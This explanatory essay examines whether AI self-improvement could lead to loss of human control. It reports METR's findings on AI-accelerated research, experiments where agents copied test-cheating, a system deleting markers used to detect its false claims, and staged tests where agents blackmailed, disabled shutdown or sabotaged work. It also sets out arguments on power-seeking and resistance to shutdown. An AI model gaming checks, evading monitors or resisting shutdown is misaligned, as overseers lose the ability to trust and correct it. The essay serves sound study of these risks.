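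The work that people at Anthropic still do is mostly judgement. The company tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Choosing what to do next is harder for Claude. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a poor next step and asked Claude to suggest one. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Claude's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated Claude's suggestion better only about 20 percent of the time.

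METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining how much faster the company's models are improving, and published its report on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central result, that since October 2025 the models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration but calls that figure very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's higher output does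 not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts because the details could show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation holds only if AI's judgement improves as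 quickly as its coding did.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in October. Its safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant speed-up of AI research, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to edit about 88 percent of changes. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30 percent faster than the earlier 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

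At the end of November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had contributed to its recent gains, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He did not say how large the effect was, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out. He also credited investments the laboratory had made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. An executive's remark without a number is weaker evidence than the October measurements. But the remark doesn't contradict the measurements, since the interview also covered models that came out after Argon, and a real speed-up of 30 percent could easily go undetected in noisy data.

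AI already speeds up AI research, at least at Anthropic, but people still choose the direction. Kavukcuoglu says that Google will never give up human oversight entirely. Premise 2 holds only if people lose this control, either because they hand over the choice of what goals successors should have or because they can no longer check what they are getting.

### Does regard for people survive repeated redesign?

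The first superintelligence might give people enough weight in its decisions, then design a successor, which designs another. If each generation keeps this regard for people with probability 0.99, and errors are never corrected, the probability that it lasts 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. After 69 generations, it is more likely gone than not. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations would fit within one human generation, so the probability that the regard lasts that long would be between 0.78 and 0.30. For a 90 percent chance of lasting 100 generations, each redesign would have to preserve this regard about 99.9 percent of the time.

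The calculation assumes that every redesign carries the same, independent risk, but real designers reuse their methods. Suppose the 1 percent stands for doubt about a single method that either always works or always fails. The chance that the regard survives is then 0.99 after one generation and after 100. The risk could also rise with each generation, because a more capable system may be harder to check. If the risk of losing the regard starts at 0.1 percent and grows by 0.1 percentage points per generation, reaching 10 percent in the hundredth, the chance that it survives all 100 is only about half of 1 percent.

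The assumption that nothing corrects errors is equally strong. Developers test new models, and they can retrain a bad one or go back to the old one. If the regard disappears in 1 percent of redesigns but each later generation has a 10 percent chance of restoring it, the probability that a given generation has it levels off at about 0.91 instead of falling towards zero. A modest rate of repair therefore does more to preserve the regard than a large reduction in the rate of error.

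However, someone has to notice an error to repair it, and a redesign can remove the means of noticing. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers rewarded it for making fewer false claims about having used its tools, it deleted the markers they used to detect such claims. At Anthropic, most of the checking is already automatic. Mint reports that an AI monitor screens every action the company's agents take, and that another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. If the monitors and the agents come from similar training, the monitors may share the agents' blind spots and miss the resulting errors.

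Favaro and Clark think misalignment, which is rare in today's models, could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. They also think the models might become good enough at research to solve the problem, or wise enough to stop if they can't.

### Would a machine fear its own successor?

A superintelligence that cared about its goals might see the risk in building a more capable successor and decide not to. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that such a successor threatens the AI that builds it in the same way that AI threatens people. The successor might have different goals and the power to pursue them at its maker's expense. It would also resist correction, because Salib expects a system whose goals have changed to protect the new ones rather than return to the old.

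The economist Joshua Gans made a related argument in 2018, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts from a well-known thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over every resource to do so. Gans supposes that this machine is not itself good at gaining power and would have to create a specialised system that is. That system could take resources from the paperclip machine as well as from people. Under some assumptions about how self-improvement works, the paperclip machine therefore does best by never creating the system, which also protects people from it.

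Yudkowsky and Soares hold the opposite view. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more intelligence. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, but the argument holds only if the smarter system keeps the original goal, which Salib and Gans doubt.

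An AI could gain a great deal without redesigning itself. It could run faster or run a million copies, which would start with its goals. This avoids much of the objection, although copies with the same goals may still behave differently in different circumstances.

An AI that understood its own workings might also solve a problem that people have not, by checking whether a new version had the same goals. This might be easier for an AI with simple goals than for one with complicated human goals. On the Lawfare podcast, Salib said that the danger should be lower than the usual story suggests if AI systems can recognise the risk of self-improvement before they are able to improve themselves. Even so, this would only delay self-improvement until the systems learned to control their successors, after which their caution would protect only their own goals.

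Competition makes restraint harder. Suppose an upgrade has a 10 percent chance of producing a successor with different goals, and a system that doesn't upgrade while its rival does has a 40 percent chance of losing everything. If neither upgrades, both are safe. But a system that only wants to protect its goals should upgrade if it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to do so, because at 25 percent the risk of holding back is also 10 percent (40 percent of 25 percent). Salib's argument works best for a single system with no rivals, or for several that can verify each other's restraint.

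The objection also assumes that the designer cares what happens to its goals. Present models write code for their successors because developers ask them to. A system like this that makes few demands could build one that makes many, without considering the consequences for itself. If cautious systems decline to improve themselves but indifferent ones go ahead, the indifferent ones will produce the next generation.

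### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this kind of filtering could matter more than any designer's intentions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection, none of which requires genes.

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
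- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions. Companies and armies adapt models to different uses and give them different restrictions. New models inherit code, data and training methods from old ones, even when developers train them from scratch. Customers copy, buy and imitate some systems far more than others. Web browsers changed in a similar way when Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome and Microsoft then built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

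Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second may earn its owner more. A system that is easy to switch off is more likely to disappear than one embedded in a firm's daily operations. The biological comparison is with lions, which kill cubs fathered by other males because lions that spare such cubs leave fewer offspring.

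Even a small advantage can let a selfish variant of AI spread widely if the advantage lasts. Suppose the variant makes up 1 percent of all AI systems and spreads 5 percent faster per generation than the rest. Its ratio to the others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so it reaches half the population when 1.05ⁿ = 99, after about 94 generations. With an advantage of 1 percent, it would take about 462 generations. At Lo and Zhao's shortest cycle of three months, 94 generations would last more than 23 years. Hendrycks thinks machines could eventually go through several generations in minutes.

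Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's amount of the trait, w is the number of descendants it leaves, and a bar means an average. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants, so the first term is the effect of selection. The second term, in which E also means an average, is the effect of any difference between descendants and their parents. The selfish variant makes the first term positive, but the equation does not determine the second, which designers can influence.

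### The domestication reply

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI systems may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but note that dogs and cattle do too. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and tend to choose docile ones. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farm foxes, allowing only the tamest to reproduce, and by the tenth generation nearly a fifth of the pups were eager for human contact. AI developers have even more control than breeders, because they can plan ahead and change a design directly. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition between AI systems need not favour selfishness as long as people do the selecting.

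Such control doesn't have to be perfect. If developers found and repaired more than about 4.8 percent of the selfish variant's copies in each generation, they would cancel its 5 percent advantage, since 1.05 × 0.952 is just under 1.

But selecting for one trait can also produce others that breeders don't want. Pugs have flat faces because people liked the look, and many of them struggle to breathe. A company under pressure from competitors may select the system that earns the most, which could be the one that best hides its violations. Unlike Belyaev's foxes, which could not pretend to be tame, a capable AI might behave well only when it expects a test. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that would help an AI to spread.

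Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went feral, reproducing without human supervision. The domestication reply therefore depends on premise 2 being false. It describes the present well, since people supervise even the work that Claude leads, but it gives no reassurance once machines decide which machines to build.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The quality of selection matters before then. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect visible test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests. An agent could honestly fail the bad test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong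 answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

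Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed its description in the record. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer judged each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat copied it. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate's warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the system had already accepted it.

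Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem reached 30 percent after three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of retention, and by that definition the experiments involve something like selection among behaviours. Agents behaved differently from one another, and other agents copied what they did, especially when an automatic check had approved it. The check acted as the breeder but rewarded the wrong trait. The results are also evidence against treating failures as independent, because one agent's cheating made the next agent much more likely to cheat. They also show that copies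 of a single model can behave very differently depending on what they have seen, so an AI would get less assurance from running copies of itself.

The AI systems themselves did not undergo selection. Their weights, the numbers that training sets, stayed fixed, and no model gained more copies or a successor by cheating. The habit of cheating also barely outlasted the conversation. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule.

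Models also differed, so developers can select among them. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, since other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. It is not yet known whether an accepted cheat would cause lasting misalignment if it entered a shared memory or the data used to train later models. If it did, later systems could inherit the tendency to cheat without ever seeing a teammate do it.

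## Would its goals conflict with human survival?

An AI agent that cheats on a programming test is still far from wanting to take over the Earth's surface. The argument that a machine's goals would give people too little weight (premise 3) and set it against them (premise 4) rests mostly on two claims about agents in general, which researchers developed years before anyone trained a large language model.

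### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, nothing guarantees that a mind far above the human level would be wiser or kinder than people, or that it would lose interest in a goal such as making paperclips. A superintelligence could want to cure diseases, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

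Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A satellite navigation system has a little of this skill. It finds the fastest route to a hospital or to a bank that the driver plans to rob. A better system finds either route sooner, but it does not change the destination.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not store a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It allows for a machine that values human welfare and for one that values only digits of pi, though Bostrom thinks the second would probably be easier to build.

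### Would a rational mind find moral truth?

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then want to do it. *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay from Oxford University Press, connects this to an old dispute between followers of David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Humeans think knowledge helps people satisfy their basic desires but does not change those desires. Kantians, in the essay's account, think some things are worth wanting and fully rational beings would end up wanting them. If the Kantians are right, a machine that at first wanted paperclips might reason its way to treating people decently.

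Bales and colleagues summarize a more specific version of the argument by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who accept that pure planning skill can serve any goal. But Müller and Cannon think a machine could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its own goals, and that such a machine would seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history could reflect on their goals and still threatened large parts of humanity.

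Bostrom replies that a machine could plan superbly without grasping moral truth. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning around it, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

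Moral truth might also fail to favour people. The Oxford essay suggests that superintelligences might discover a cosmic purpose to which people are irrelevant, and that machines designed to be friendly could be especially likely to do so. It argues that a reliably friendly machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and experiences, which would make it the kind of rational agent whose values might converge on that purpose.

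The objection therefore holds only if moral truths exist, the machine finds them, they change its goals, and they require it to leave room for people. Even humans often change very little after accepting a moral claim. For example, many people who believe factory farming is wrong still buy its products.

### How large an error would be fatal?

The orthogonality thesis leaves open which goals developers would produce. Bales and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that human intentions, training material and technical limits will constrain the goals of future systems. Training a system on human writing, for example, makes some goals more likely than others.

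Grace argues that a machine's values need not be perfect. People's values differ, even after long reflection, so human values cover a range. A future decided by a machine with values in that range might be no worse for a given person than one decided by other people. Society can also use incentives to keep in line creatures with a wider range of values, as it does with most of its worst members, although Grace expects this wider range to be smaller for more capable creatures.

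Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component could ruin the result. A machine given every human value except the dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace compares this with drawing a face. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Similarly, someone writing down human values could leave out the dislike of boredom, while a system that learns from examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong.

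The comparison has a weak point. Anyone can see that a nose is missing, but an error in a machine's goals might appear only in a situation that training never covered, such as a real opportunity to take control. Grace also allows that a system might understand that it is in training and pretend to have the intended goals. Its real goals could then be almost anything.

Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is a small piece of evidence that an advanced system would not take instructions with absurd literalness. It is much weaker evidence about the system's goals, because a machine with very different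 goals could give the same answer. Models' behaviour when their goals conflict with people's is better evidence.

### Means that serve almost any end

A machine with a strange final goal would do little harm if it pursued that goal modestly. The main reason to doubt that it would be modest is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can require the same means. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

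In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, Steve Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot that develops several behaviors without anyone programming them separately. The robot will resist being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will protect its goal, because a later version that no longer cared about chess would play less of it. It will also try to improve its software and to acquire more space, time, energy and matter.

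The exact goal matters, however. If the robot keeps a count of its wins and its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it could change the number and stop playing. Omohundro thinks designers can avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what happens in the world, but a goal of that kind also gives a machine reasons to interfere with the world.

Bostrom reworked the idea into a list of five means that would help with a wide range of goals:

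- **Survival.** An agent that still exists next year can keep working towards its goal.
- **Keeping its goals.** An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. But it might deliberately adopt a new goal of keeping its promises if nobody would otherwise make deals with it.
- **Better thinking.** Clearer reasoning usually leads to better decisions, but it has costs. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.
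- **Better technology.** More efficient tools produce more of what the agent wants from the same materials.
- **More resources.** Energy and matter can serve almost any goal once the agent has the technology to use them.

The last item matters most for premise 4. Bostrom argues that even a machine with no neighbours to impress would seek more than a modest amount of computing power, because self-copying spacecraft would let it expand using very few of its own resources. It would only need to build and launch one successful probe, whose copies would carry out the rest of the expansion. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources for extra calculations and stronger defences. He adds that the reasoning is less clear when there are other powerful agents, since a machine that starts late may find that others have already claimed everything.

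Bostrom also warns against trusting a machine because it behaves well while it needs people. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi will cooperate as long as cooperation produces the most digits. If it comes to expect that it could compute more without people, it will turn on them. Whether this happens would depend partly on what people could offer in trade.

### A theorem about keeping options open

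Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the claim for a standard model of decision-making. In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The reward function lists these rewards, and an optimal agent chooses the path with the highest total, usually giving later rewards less weight.

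The computer game Pac-Man provides a small decision tree. Pac-Man is at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can then choose between a cherry and an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. There are six ways to assign the points:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
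| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases because two of the three endings lie to the right, although none of the cases rewards survival itself. If nine endings lay to the right and one to the left, going right would be best in nine cases out of ten.

The proof generalizes this count. If a list of rewards makes death the best ending, swapping death's reward with the cherry's makes survival best. Swapping death's reward with the apple's does the same and produces a different list. Each list that favours death therefore has two partners that favour survival, and no two lists that favour death share a partner.

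Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by the average reward that an agent could obtain from a state if it had many different reward functions and pursued each perfectly:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, γ is the discount factor and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can get from s onwards, and E means an average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change where it already is, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state with only one possible future, such as being off, has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose between two permanent endings, the state's power is 2/3, and with nine it is 9/10.

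In environments with certain symmetries, which often include those where people can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. This depends on how much the agent values future rewards, which is set by the discount factor γ. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and in the paper's main example it is equally likely to prefer a room with few exits or one with many.

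Real machines are not perfect optimizers, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that a system can tend toward survival without being one. It is enough that developers can redirect the system by changing its settings, so that for every setting that leads to death, several others lead to survival. This covers agents that choose badly, and trivially even one that picks endings at random. It excludes a Pac-Man agent that walks into the ghost whatever its settings. Turner and Tadepalli expect more powerful training methods to be easier to redirect, because people want general systems that they can use for many different tasks.

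### What "most reward functions" leaves out

The theorem counts possible reward functions, but it does not estimate how often training would produce each one. Four of the six lists in the Pac-Man example favour survival, yet a developer who wanted Pac-Man to die could choose one of the other two. Turner and Tadepalli also note that a trained system need not have reward as its goal. Reward changes the system during training, and may leave it with some other goal or no stable goal.

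Thorstad compares this with a person who could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of reshuffling the person's values over these four outcomes would make a crime look best. But nobody thinks that most people are harmless only by luck. Their upbringing and capacity for moral learning make some sets of values much more likely than others, and adding more possible crimes would not make them more dangerous. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to have similar advantages. This assumes that learning what is right would also make the machine want it, which is not guaranteed under the orthogonality thesis.

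A second objection is that the count depends on how the outcomes are divided. In the version with nine endings beyond survival, being off is best for only one reward function in ten. Thorstad suggests replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states and the outside world has nine endings, Dreamland is best for 69 percent of randomly chosen reward functions. Either designers can remove much of the danger by telling machines about Dreamland, or a clever machine would see that one sheep-counting state is as good as another, in which case counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

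A defender of the theorem can reply that a machine that stays on can do many different things, whereas the states in Dreamland hardly differ. This reply is sensible, but it requires knowing which differences matter to the machine's goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

An agent that avoids shutdown would also not necessarily displace people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it. Their theorem does make resistance to shutdown harder to dismiss as science fiction, because ordinary goals can lead to it. How likely such resistance is depends on what training does.

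### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's broader target is an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises of its own, all about what will be true by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned agents will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
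4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's version does not require machines to design their successors, and he discusses in more detail why developers would release a dangerous system. Bales and colleagues report that Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 percent.

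Thorstad thinks the third and fourth of Carlsmith's premises depend on instrumental convergence, and that people use the term for three different claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power. The third is that they would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Only the third claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, but most of the arguments establish only that power is useful.

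Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. So the usefulness of money does not show that he would pursue it by every available means. He also hopes to receive his salary every month but has no wish to rule the world, so pursuing something does not show that an agent wants an unlimited amount of it.

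A machine that cares about people to some degree could still be dangerous, because a large enough gain can outweigh its concern for them. Thorstad calls this rapid swamping. Suppose a machine values each new mathematical proof at 1 and human survival at 1 billion. If displacing people would free enough computing power for 2 billion extra proofs, it would displace them. But if each further proof were worth less, so that all possible proofs together were worth at most 500 million, it would not displace people for any amount of computing power. Valuing human survival can protect people only if the machine values it more than the most it could gain by displacing them.

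### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of instrumental convergence survives this kind of criticism. In the model, agents have random final goals and always maximize the average value of their results. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more or less likely. If one situation offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

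Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, which makes power a poorer guide to what an agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25 percent, with the rest at about 8 percent each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes all the others will take the first option, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives only a 92 percent chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome will take the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance of that outcome instead of 11 percent. Both agents want power, but of different kinds. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose in every case.

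This problem mostly disappears when an agent can gain near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have little reason to care what kind of power it had. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about machines that have a good chance of gaining such power, unless they are already nearly satisfied or would have to give up a great deal to try. It predicts less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face strong opposition.

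A machine that is satisfied with its situation has much less reason to seize power, as a rough calculation shows. Let 1 be the best result an agent can imagine, and suppose that a bid for power yields 0.99 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent whose present situation is worth 0.9 should try only if its chance of success is above 91 percent, while one whose situation is worth 0.1 should try at anything above about 10 percent. Now suppose that both agents care somewhat about people, so the harm caused by success would lower its value to them by 0.2. The contented agent would never try, because even certain success would leave it worse off. The discontented one would still try at anything above about 13 percent, so its regard for people would barely deter it.

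The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with random desires and reached a more sceptical conclusion. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count power among them. If "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without sacrifice, then it is useful by definition, and the claim that it is a convergent goal becomes uninteresting. Thorstad reports that Gallow does find a tendency to keep options open but doubts it would lead machines to disempower people, because doing so might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Bales and colleagues note that these negative results are limited because they assume random desires. Training could produce systems that are more or less inclined to seek power than a random agent.

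Tarsney also points out that one person's power doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept whatever the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Power becomes scarce when people want different things and won't give way. A machine that gains new abilities therefore doesn't necessarily take power from people, but it becomes their rival if it wants something they would refuse to allow.

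### Does the fear project human drives onto machines?

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, like Steven Pinker, attribute the fear of power-seeking machines to anthropomorphism. They argue that people want status and dominance because their ancestors gained food and mates by winning contests. A machine has no such ancestors, so they see no reason to expect it to want to rule anyone, however intelligent it is.

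Projecting human traits onto machines is a good objection to stories in which robots resent their masters. Bostrom makes a similar point using the covers of old science fiction magazines, where insect-like aliens carry off attractive women as if an insect would share the artist's taste. But he applies the objection to kindness and good taste as well as to ambition. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be benevolent because wise people are benevolent is also projecting human traits onto it.

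Instrumental convergence does not require a desire to dominate. In an example from Scientific American, a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee may disable its off switch because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason, since most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do so. Turner and colleagues make a similar point, as their proof does not involve emotions, evolution or competition for mates.

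The reply shows that a machine could seek power without human drives, but it still assumes that the machine has a goal in the outside world and will search widely for ways to achieve it. Many programs have no such goal and don't search that widely. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. More computing power would help it look further ahead on the board, but would never lead it to try to stop anyone from unplugging it. That is true of a chess program, but it is less reassuring about an AI agent that can run almost any command on a computer, because some of those commands affect whether the agent keeps running.

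Systems trained on human writing also weaken the original objection. They did not evolve, but they learn from billions of pages written by people who did, including many stories about the fear of death and the struggle for power. Training might therefore pass on some human motives by imitation.

### Goals that can be satisfied

Much of the argument assumes a machine that always pursues more of something and will use any means to get it. Grace doubts that useful machines have to be like this. A thermostat pushes a room towards 20 degrees without looking for new ways to heat it. A system that did look for them might upgrade the windows, influence the local culture or build a mining empire to pay for perfect heating. Between these extremes, Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north when in the hallway. It might tidy a house very well without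 ever considering what else would make houses tidier.

Omohundro thinks such systems would tend to become more consistent. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles and waste fuel, so it would have a reason to fix its preferences. Grace answers that a clumsy fix could leave the system just as inconsistent as before, and that a robot made of fixed responses might have none that leads it to examine itself. Customers also may not want a system that relentlessly maximizes a goal, just as employers often prefer workers who follow the rules to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

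Time limits also restrain a machine. As Grace observes, someone who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to spend years saving for better training. Caring less about the future is weaker protection than a time limit. Suppose a machine produces one unit of what it wants each year, but could produce nothing for 20 years while taking control of more resources, then produce ten units a year forever. The plan is worthwhile if 10 × γ²⁰ is greater than 1, so γ, the machine's yearly discount factor, must be above about 0.89. If the machine could eventually produce a thousand units a year, γ would need to be above only about 0.71. A large enough gain can therefore make the plan worthwhile even for a fairly impatient machine, but not for one that stops caring about outcomes before the 20 years are over.

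A goal with an upper limit is safer than one without, but Bostrom shows that it can still go wrong. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking its count. Suppose it is 99 percent sure, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points of certainty, the next adds 0.09, and the gains never reach zero. If checking carries no penalty, the machine never stops and can always use more resources. If each check carries a penalty equal to the value of 0.1 percentage points of certainty, it stops after one. A machine that needed only 99 percent certainty would not check at all.

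A machine is most likely to become a rival if its goal has no upper limit or deadline and it actively searches for new ways to achieve that goal. Many owners would like to ask a machine to "make this company as profitable as possible," which is such a goal if taken literally. A machine with a modest goal would have little reason to compete for land or energy, though it might still resist people who tried to stop it before it finished.

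Modest goals also limit only the resources each machine uses. If developers run a billion agents and each needs only one kilowatt, together they need a billion kilowatts, roughly a third of the world's average electricity consumption.

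## How present AI systems act when their goals and people's collide

Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in staged situations where an agent that obeyed people would lose something, such as its continued operation. Some agents blackmailed people, disabled shutdown programs or secretly sabotaged their work. These experiments are the most direct evidence on premises 3 and 4, but it is hard to tell from them what goals a model has.

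An AI agent that disables its off switch may have the goal of continuing to exist, or it may do so only because a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. It may be competing with people for something, such as energy or the final say over a decision. Or it may have no lasting motive and simply be continuing the kind of story in which AI characters rebel.

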